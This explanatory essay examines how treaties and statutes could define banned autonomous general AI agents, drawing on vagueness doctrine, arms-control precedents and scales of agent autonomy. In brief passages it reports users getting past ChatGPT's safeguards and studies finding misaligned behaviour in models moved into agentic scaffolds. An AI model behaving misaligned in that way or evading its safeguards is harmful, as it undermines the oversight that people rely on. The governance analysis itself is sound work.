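# Defining prohibited autonomous general AI in treaties and statutes

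## Why a ban on general AI agents needs a legal definition

A general AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue goals across many kinds of tasks. It may search the web, write and run programs, spend money or send messages, and it chooses the order of those steps without human direction. Early versions are already on sale. Since 2025, researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed that governments ban the most capable of these agents and leave other AI lawful. Such a ban needs to define the systems it forbids. This is difficult because those systems share most of their parts with the ones that supporters of a ban want to keep.

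### The proposal, its supporters and its opponents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that campaigns on AI risk, thinks people will and should keep building AI. But in *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, high generality (competence across many tasks) and high autonomy (freedom from human direction) until someone can guarantee that they are secure. He recommends four measures: tracking of computing power, hard caps on it, strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI, and safety standards that rise with capability and risk. A cap on computing power can be set as a number, but courts can apply the liability rule only if they can tell which systems are highly autonomous, general and capable.

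The constructive half is to build AI that engineers can check for safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They doubt that testing can supply such guarantees for advanced AI, and point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around the company's precautions within a day of the release. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Together, the two halves amount to a conditional ban, under which general agents stay forbidden until their developers can show that they are safe.

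The best-known public demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures that month, and the count on the Statement's page later reached 71,390. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading matters legally because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it works somewhat like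 a licensing regime, and a legislature would have to define both what is banned and what evidence would end the ban.

Even the Statement's explanatory note and the institute's own press release define superintelligence differently. The note describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat every human at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the note's. That difference is harmless in a petition but could decide a case under a criminal statute.

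Legislators and institutes have since taken up the demand. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would halt progress in general AI, possibly for decades, while preserving current beneficial uses.

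President Trump, the most powerful opponent of a ban, told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech, he announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If the government follows through, its official term for the banned systems will also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters, so a statute will have to describe what it forbids without relying on the name.

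Other opponents argue that if the United States slows down and China does not, the restriction only changes who leads. Sanders responds that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear treaty despite their hostility. The definition matters more in a treaty of this kind, because rival states can hold each other only to a limit that each can verify on the other's territory. A third group sees talk of catastrophe as advertising for the industry and would rather focus on AI's human-scale effects, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

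A regulator would need the definition from the first day of any ban, because it would have to decide whether products already in use were prohibited. Axios reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced his plan, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches humans on nearly all cognitive tasks.

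### The technical terms

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. During training, developers run examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The first stage, pre-training, uses up to trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of scientists led by Bengio. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for instance on radiological images, to adapt it to a particular use.

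Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This total is easy to confuse with the chips' speed, which engineers measure in operations per second, and "compute" can also mean the hardware. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which of these it counts.

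Inference means running a trained model on new inputs. It does not change the model's weights, but a developer can often get better answers by letting the model compute for longer on each input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this extra computation and to further training after the initial stage.

A system is one or more models plus the other software that makes them usable. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters in law because a rule about models often applies to different companies than a rule about systems.

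*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan toward goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, "with little to no human oversight". Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary code runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

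The model by itself therefore does very little. It retains nothing between one call and the next, and the persistence that people associate with an agent comes from the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses this as a pair,

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t),

where A_t is the agent at time t, θ_t the weights of its model and Σ_t its scaffold. Both carry a time index because both can change while the agent is in use. Usage is not uniform: *SIA* (2026) reserves the word scaffold (or "harness") for the fixed code around the model, such as the standing instructions and the routines that pass the model's requests to its tools. A law that regulated scaffolds would have to settle whether it meant the code as shipped or the code as it stands after a week of operation.

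### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that the law ought to permit, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that the law ought to ban. An over-inclusive definition deprives society of useful products and exposes harmless developers to punishment. An under-inclusive one leaves some dangerous systems legal, and developers can use it to work out how to redesign a banned system so that the ban no longer applies.

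A borrowed definition can easily make a ban too broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to several related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. That is reasonable for a scientific survey, but a statute that banned highly capable "general-purpose AI" in the same sense might outlaw this research tool. The report's glossary also describes narrow AI as designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and a defence lawyer could argue that AlphaFold 3 fits that description just as well.

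### Six test systems

Six fixed examples make it possible to compare definitions. The first five resemble systems that companies run or could assemble today, and the sixth is hypothetical.

- (A) A protein-structure predictor. It receives a chemical sequence and returns a predicted shape. It does this better than any human and does nothing else.
- (B) A driverless taxi. It steers, brakes and chooses routes for hours without human direction, in traffic where a mistake can kill, but driving is all it can do.
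- (C) A frontier chat model without tools. It answers questions on almost any subject at or above expert level. It has no web access, no lasting memory and no means of running code, so its only output is text for a human reader.
- (D) The same model as C, with identical weights, in a scaffold that gives it a browser, a command line, a file for notes and a budget. A person sets a goal once, and the agent works on it for days.
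- (E) Several hundred narrow agents and a coordinating program. One agent reconciles invoices, another tests software, a third negotiates freight prices. The coordinator divides a large goal into pieces, hands each piece to a suitable agent and assembles the results.
- (F) A general planner behind a proof checker. It can devise plans in as many fields as D, but no action takes effect until a machine has checked a formal proof that the action meets a written safety specification.

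The classifications below assume that the model in C and D is capable enough to worry supporters of a ban. Under Aguirre's three properties, A and B should be lawful, since A lacks generality and autonomy and B lacks generality. D has all three properties and is the intended target. E should be treated like D if the whole system can do what D does, even though each part would be lawful alone. F should be lawful if its proofs are sound, because the constructive half of the proposal is meant to encourage such systems. C is the disputed case. It takes no actions, so a ban on agents would not cover it. But the halt that the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes covers all work that advances general capabilities, so it would stop the training of any stronger successor to C, whether or not anyone planned to turn that successor into an agent.

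### Why C against D, and D against F, are the hard pairs

C and D contain the same model, with the same weights and training compute, and they would give the same answers in a written examination. In the notation above, they share θ and differ only in Σ. Any criterion based on the model alone must treat them alike, so it either bans the chat model or permits the agent.

Regulating the scaffold may not be enough, because a scaffold is ordinary software that anyone with access to the model can write. If C is lawful and widely available, someone may be able to turn it into D with a few days' programming. Sanders and Casar's bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, addresses this by covering any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. C may then be banned too, depending on how "easily" is interpreted.

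A regulator also cannot examine C and infer how D will behave. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) collects several relevant findings. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent misaligned behaviour once a model moved from chat to agentic work. Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 embodied tasks and found that an agent's architecture affected safety more than the underlying model did. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bare model's answers poorly predict how an agent built on it will behave, though it presents its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. These results concern safety, and a legal definition might depend on capability instead, but they still make a certificate for C weak evidence about D.

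D and F raise the opposite difficulty, because they differ internally but can look the same from outside. Both are general, may be highly intelligent, and may run for days without consulting anyone. F can do this because a program, not a person, approves its actions. The two might score equally on a capability test. The proof separates them, so a law that permits F and bans D has to evaluate proofs.

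That is a lot to ask of a court or an agency. A proof of safety depends on a specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically how actions lead to effects. If the world model leaves out something important, an action can be harmful even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accurate world models, precise safety specifications and formal verification at scale are all difficult. Until engineers solve these problems, a legislature risks banning too much or too little. If it bans every general and autonomous system, it bans F and removes much of the reason to develop systems like it. If it exempts every agent that comes with a machine-checked proof, the developer of D can attach a trivial proof, such as one that the agent never exceeds its memory allowance.

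## How exact a prohibition has to be

No law is perfectly exact, and courts routinely apply words such as "reasonable" and "dangerous". A ban on general agents could therefore leave some borderline cases uncertain. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on whether the ban is a criminal statute, which threatens individuals with prison, or a treaty, which binds states that distrust each other.

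### Fair notice and even enforcement

To protect the accused, a criminal law should be precise enough that people can find out beforehand what it forbids and prosecutors cannot decide case by case whom it covers. US courts enforce both principles through the vagueness doctrine, which they derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

The leading modern case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to 10 years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised this to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It defined violent felonies to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors argued that this last category covered Johnson's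 earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

The Supreme Court struck down the clause because it combined two uncertainties. Earlier decisions required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done, with no agreed way to do so. Judges then had to decide whether that case was risky enough for the clause to apply, by comparing it with four listed crimes that differed widely in risk. The Court had already interpreted the clause in four cases without finding a workable test, and Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion treated those failures as further evidence of vagueness.

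The majority also rejected the idea that a few clear cases can save a vague law. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unjust. By the same reasoning, Congress could not defend a vague AI ban by arguing that it clearly covers a machine able to overthrow the government.

Scalia denied that *Johnson* threatened the dozens of laws that use phrases like "substantial risk". He said that applying an imprecise standard to real facts differs from applying it to an imagined crime. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have upheld the clause by applying it to the defendant's actual conduct. Rory Little, writing on SCOTUSblog, asked whether the real problem was the method of imagining ordinary cases. If it was, *Johnson* leaves legislators considerable room to use imprecise words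 about real systems.

Sanders and Casar's bill would test how exact a prohibition has to be. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A court would have an actual system to examine, but if it had to apply the words "could lead to", it would have to predict what might lead to a machine that nobody has built. That resembles the speculation the Court rejected in *Johnson*. If the list of six is complete, the court could ignore that phrase and interpret only the listed characteristics.

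The words "greatly" and "automate" have their own difficulties. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly". The word "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the ban would cover products already in use.

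European law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires that people can work out their obligations and act accordingly. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) combines the US and EU principles into six requirements for legal definitions. A definition must avoid both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements conflict. For example, a ban on one named model would be precise but would become obsolete when the next model came out.

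### Rules and standards

Legislators can choose how much of the definition to settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes what is forbidden before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on driving "at an unreasonable speed", leaves a court to decide afterwards what it meant in each case.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice in terms of cost. Rules cost more to write, since somebody has to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, since everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. As a simplified version, suppose that a rule costs F more to write than a standard but saves an amount s each time someone applies it. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper when

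n × s > F.

Speeding is so common that a rule is clearly better than a standard. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so based on frequency alone, a standard might be better for regulating that training.

There are still two reasons to prefer a rule for AI. Courts decide what a standard requires only after somebody has acted, and supporters of a ban fear harms that no court could reverse. Developers also know more than any agency about what their systems can do, so under a standard they could disclose selectively and dispute the rest.

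Rules are easy to evade. A company that may not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations can stop just short of that number, or find a method that gets the same result with fewer. A standard such as "unreasonably dangerous AI" is harder to evade, but it gives an honest developer little guidance and resembles the grocery law that the Court struck down.

An unclear legal standard tends to favour those who would rather not comply, and the European Union's AI Act may already be an example. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

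### How earlier bans drew the line

A treaty needs precision for different reasons than a statute does. Usually no court can impose a reading on a state that rejects it, so the parties need to agree from the start on what the words mean. They also need to detect violations on each other's territory, so a definition that is clear to lawyers can still fail if it depends on a fact that inspectors cannot observe.

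The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, because industry needs many of them. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but was also a weapon in the First World War. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The condition on types and quantities matters because inspectors, who cannot see intentions, can compare a stockpile with a factory's needs.

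The drafters made the Convention easier to verify by adding three schedules of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The ban is hard to evade because any poison is illegal as a weapon, even a new one that nobody has listed. The parties can amend the schedules by a faster procedure than the one for the treaty itself. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, the family of poisons used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England.

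Nuclear treaties show that a definition can cause trouble. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" and defines neither term. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states had concluded a year earlier, defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. This wording left open whether a state could build nuclear explosives for peaceful uses, such as digging canals. Argentina and Brazil thought the treaty allowed this, while other governments replied that such devices could not be told apart from bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the dispute because its broader phrase, though undefined, covers every nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.

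The Tlatelolco definition also excludes a missile or other carrier if it is separable from the explosive device. Drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar choice about whether to exclude scaffolds. Test system D is an agent made by adding a scaffold to test system C, a chat model, and the scaffold is separable in the same sense. But removing it leaves only C, which takes no actions, whereas a warhead is still a bomb without its missile.

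The Non-Proliferation Treaty could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined partly because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly monitor the material a bomb needs, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI ban should likewise name concrete precursors, and gives 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as examples of what nuclear treaties banned. The recommendation is reasonable, but the treaties don't ban holding those amounts. The IAEA uses them to plan inspections because it assumes a state might make one bomb from either, and a state may lawfully hold far more under safeguards.

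The US government lists controlled substances in schedules, which it updates through public rulemaking (*McFadden v. United States*, 2015). Chemists could stay ahead of the schedules by altering a molecule slightly, so Congress passed the Analogue Act in 1986. The Act treats an unlisted drug as a listed one if it is intended for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a listed drug in chemical structure and in its actual, claimed or intended effect on the nervous system. In practice, prosecutors have to prove both similarities.

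Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with cocaine-like effects, under labels such as "not for human consumption". A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's decision because the jury instructions had not fully conveyed what he had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors can show either that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a controlled substance, even if he had never heard of the law banning analogues. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness because it narrows the ban and limits prosecutors' discretion.

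That did not make "substantially similar" precise. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in a brief supporting McFadden (NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015)) that federal appeals courts used markedly different tests for structural similarity and that scientists had not agreed on one either. The brief is advocacy, but it identifies a real weakness of similarity tests, which are only as clear as the measure of similarity they rely on.

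An AI statute could use the same technique by listing D as a banned system and extending the ban to anything substantially similar in both structure and effect. Suppose "structure" meant the model's weights and "effect" meant the tasks the system can carry out. The ban would then cover close copies of D. C would stay lawful because it shares D's weights but cannot carry out tasks in the world. E, the several hundred narrow agents under a coordinator, would also stay lawful because its weights differ, even though it is a dangerous substitute that may achieve everything D does. F, the planner behind a proof checker, is a system the law should encourage, but the ban might cover it if its developer had built it on D's model.

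The knowledge requirement is also harder to apply to AI. A chemist can know a molecule's structure before selling it, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Sanders and Casar's bill also punishes reckless violations, according to Reason, so a court could convict a developer who ignored a serious risk without knowing that the system had a banned characteristic. This prevents developers from escaping liability by not testing their models. But a recklessness standard gives the statute less protection against a vagueness challenge than a knowledge requirement would.

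### The argument from indefinability

Some opponents of a ban think that the attempt to define superintelligence fails at the start. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has reached it. Forkast, a news site, cites *Science* for the view that experts have not agreed on what the term means and that its definition is "hypothetical and unfalsifiable". The full argument has three premises:

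1. A government may ban something only if the people bound by the ban can tell what it forbids.
2. They can tell only if the law defines the thing to be prevented.
3. Nobody can define superintelligence.

It would follow that no government may ban it.

The first premise is sound for criminal law, where *Johnson* supports it. Treaties are looser in practice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has operated for over half a century with undefined terms, and states opened talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 without agreeing on a definition of them. But states that want to verify compliance still need a clear account of what they are looking for.

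A law can prevent one thing by banning another that is easier to identify. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a draft that prohibits artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which it defines loosely by comparison with human performance, and separately prohibits any system that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. The draft calls its numerical limits "imperfect proxies" and requires a review at least once a year. If a court found the first prohibition too vague, the second would still be clear enough to apply.

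A prohibition can be precise and still rely on a poor proxy for the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the US ban on "assault weapons" identified guns by model and by largely aesthetic features, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Owners could tell what the law forbade, but in the commenter's view the forbidden features had little to do with the deaths it was meant to prevent. An AI ban based on training compute could fail in the same way if compute stopped tracking capability.

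The third premise combines two claims. If it means that nobody can say what superintelligence is, it is plainly wrong, since Raus himself describes superintelligence as the point at which models surpass the smartest humans. Legal scholars have also defined it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, defines it as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on legal personality, defines it as an intellect that exceeds human capacities in "almost all meaningful fields of activity". These definitions are adequate for academic discussion, where nobody has to decide whether a particular product qualifies.

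The critics' stronger claim is that nobody has a definition that drafters agree on and that officials could apply to a particular system. They have a point, since even accounts of a single bill differ. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times described the target of Sanders and Casar's bill as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, while the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office has "match or exceed", across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system exactly as good as a human would be legal under the first wording and banned under the second, and neither specifies which humans a court should compare it with.

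Schuett reaches a similar conclusion without opposing regulation. He doubts that any definition of general intelligence could be precise enough for law. He expects the objection that courts handle imprecise words all the time, and answers that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He recommends that legislators instead define capabilities that could lead to general AI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

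Sanders and Casar later adopted this strategy, although Reason notes that their bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Schuett's definition would not help them much. It could cover B, the driverless taxi, if the taxi's software learned from its own trips. It could also miss D if D designed a better successor without changing its own weights, because the improvement would then be in another system. Precursors may be easier to define than superintelligence, but their definitions still need careful drafting.

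### Whether a ban needs a physical object

Someone who accepts all this could still object that the precedents are easier cases than AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory can identify a nerve agent or a bath salt from a sample. A model is a file that anyone can copy, and its weights do not show what it will do once someone gives it tools. On this view, earlier drafters could use loose wording because they were prohibiting physical substances that tests could identify.

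The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty uses chips as the physical object of control. It defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability no inspector could safely test. It presumes that unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly uses quantities as evidence of purpose, but under the MIRI draft, exceeding the limit is enough to establish it. Such a presumption may be acceptable between states, but a US prosecutor would have trouble using it to prove a crime of intent, because the government must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt.

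*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out what inspectors would look for. States would have to keep any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored facilities. To keep the limits current, the head of a new international agency could change them immediately in urgent cases. The change would last thirty days, after which the agency's executive council would have to approve it. This process is much faster than amending a treaty and resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's use of schedules.

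Chips are still a weaker basis for a prohibition than plutonium. Every plutonium bomb uses up its own plutonium, so a state that controls the metal controls the number of bombs. A developer needs a large cluster to train a frontier model, but usually far fewer chips to run a copy of it. Monitoring chips can therefore help stop a developer from training D's model, but it does much less to stop someone with a copy of C from turning it into D.

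Yet the objection overstates how much a ban depends on a physical object. San Francisco and Boston, as Schuett notes, have banned their governments from using facial recognition software for law enforcement. Those bans define the software by its application, identifying people from images of their faces, and the definition stays just as clear when the program is copied. A general agent is harder to define because it has no single application. The same agent might book freight and write software, so a law that banned it without relying on chips would have to describe how it works or what it can do.

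## Autonomy: when a system acts without human direction

A law that described banned AI by how it operates would probably start with autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human direction. Autonomy is the most visible difference between C, the chat model, and D, the agent built on it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes it as "independence of action". A statute would have to be more exact, because people use the word for several properties that don't always occur together.

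### Three properties with one name

A system may act without a person approving each step. It may choose its own subgoals to reach a goal that a person supplies. It may also work for hours or days before returning to a person. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A payroll program runs for years without choosing any subgoals, while a research agent may draft its own plan but wait for permission before each action.

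| Test system | Acts without approval | Chooses subgoals | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, protein predictor | Takes no actions | No | No |
| B, driverless taxi | Yes | Only routes and manoeuvres | For hours |
| C, chat model | Takes no actions | Only within an answer | No |
| D, general agent | Yes | Yes | For days |
| E, narrow agents with a coordinator | Yes, if nobody supervises the coordinator | The coordinator does | As long as the coordinator runs |
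| F, planner behind a proof checker | Yes, since a program does the checking | Yes | Yes |

A definition that required all three would exclude A and C and include D and E. It would also include F, which supporters of a ban want to keep. Whether it included B would depend on whether picking a route counts as choosing a subgoal.

Computer scientists also use "autonomy" in another sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, a driverless taxi that followed hand-written rules would have little autonomy. If a statute left "autonomous" undefined, both sides in a case could call expert witnesses who used the word correctly but disagreed about whether a system was autonomous.

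Autonomy in any of these senses can be harmless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but processes figures continuously in the background without supervision. The paper rates this agent high in autonomy and low in agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out.

### Scales of autonomy

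Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea equipment. It cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

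Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they set out five levels based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and carries out nothing unapproved | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on its own share of the tasks | Edit the plan or take over at any time |
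| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Approve, reject or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

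In their running example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

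A legislature could not copy this scale unchanged, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In E, the coordinating program could direct every move of the agent that reconciles invoices. That agent and several hundred others would then be at level 1, even though no human directed any of them. A statute would have to specify involvement by a natural person.

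Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the car industry's levels. Their scale describes how far a system depends on its principal, the person or group it acts for:

- A.0, no autonomy: the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can do a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
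- A.2, partial: it can do a range of automated tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate: it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- A.5, full: it does all tasks without oversight or control.

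"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of an AI agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. The ability to break a goal into subgoals, which is probably what worries supporters of a ban most, counts as goal complexity. An agent could therefore score high on autonomy without having that ability.

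Their ratings of four systems show that autonomy works badly as the sole criterion. They give Waymo's driverless car A.4, and A.3 to both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has tools. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model without tools, gets A.2. A ban that started at A.4 would have covered the car but not Claude, and one that started at A.3 would have covered AlphaGo, which only plays Go. The other dimensions separate these systems better. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for both efficacy and generality, while Claude scores 3 for both.

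A regulator would also have to measure the level. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of tasks with a user on standby. In the first round the user does nothing, and in each later round the user helps more, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate T. If p(ℓ) is the agent's success rate when the user plays the role at level ℓ, the agent's level is the highest ℓ for which

p(ℓ) ≥ T.

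This test partly measures competence. A clumsy agent running without supervision would fail the first round and score below level 5. A capable agent that must wait for approval would also score below 5, because it would stall in the first round, but it would reach 5 once its developer deleted the few lines of code that make it wait.

### What existing legal wordings catch

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition, even a program that needs manual inputs is independent enough if it generates its output by itself. All six test systems qualify, including A. This breadth is tolerable in the Act because its duties and prohibitions depend on other criteria,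 but the phrase sets no threshold that a ban could use.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a UK draft from a campaign group, is much more specific. It lists four "precursor skills", such as mounting cyberattacks and acquiring money, and each counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". Under clause 5(4), a system has a skill independently if it is capable of exercising it while the involvement of any natural person is:

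- (a) "nominal or perfunctory";
- (b) confined to supplying resources or access, or to carrying out what the system directs; or
- (c) otherwise too little to amount to meaningful human direction or control over the material steps.

Paragraph (b) can cover a system that has no tools. Suppose C writes out a cyberattack one command at a time, and a person types each command into a computer and pastes the result back. The person contributes only access and execution at C's direction, so C has the skill independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly treat a chat model as acting in a "mediated" environment, where it affects the world through the people who read its answers. The drafters may have intended this result, since a system that can act through people is dangerous, but it means clause 5(4) does not separate C from D.

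Paragraph (c) is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would decide after the conduct which steps were "material" and how much direction was "meaningful". The bill's main offences carry up to life imprisonment.

Clause 6(3) contains a separate test for AI systems that carry out AI research. A system acts with "material autonomy" if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods, and no natural person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This comes closer to the choice of subgoals than to freedom from supervision. (The draft also has a slip here. Clause 6(3) applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which is itself, when it evidently means subsection (2).)

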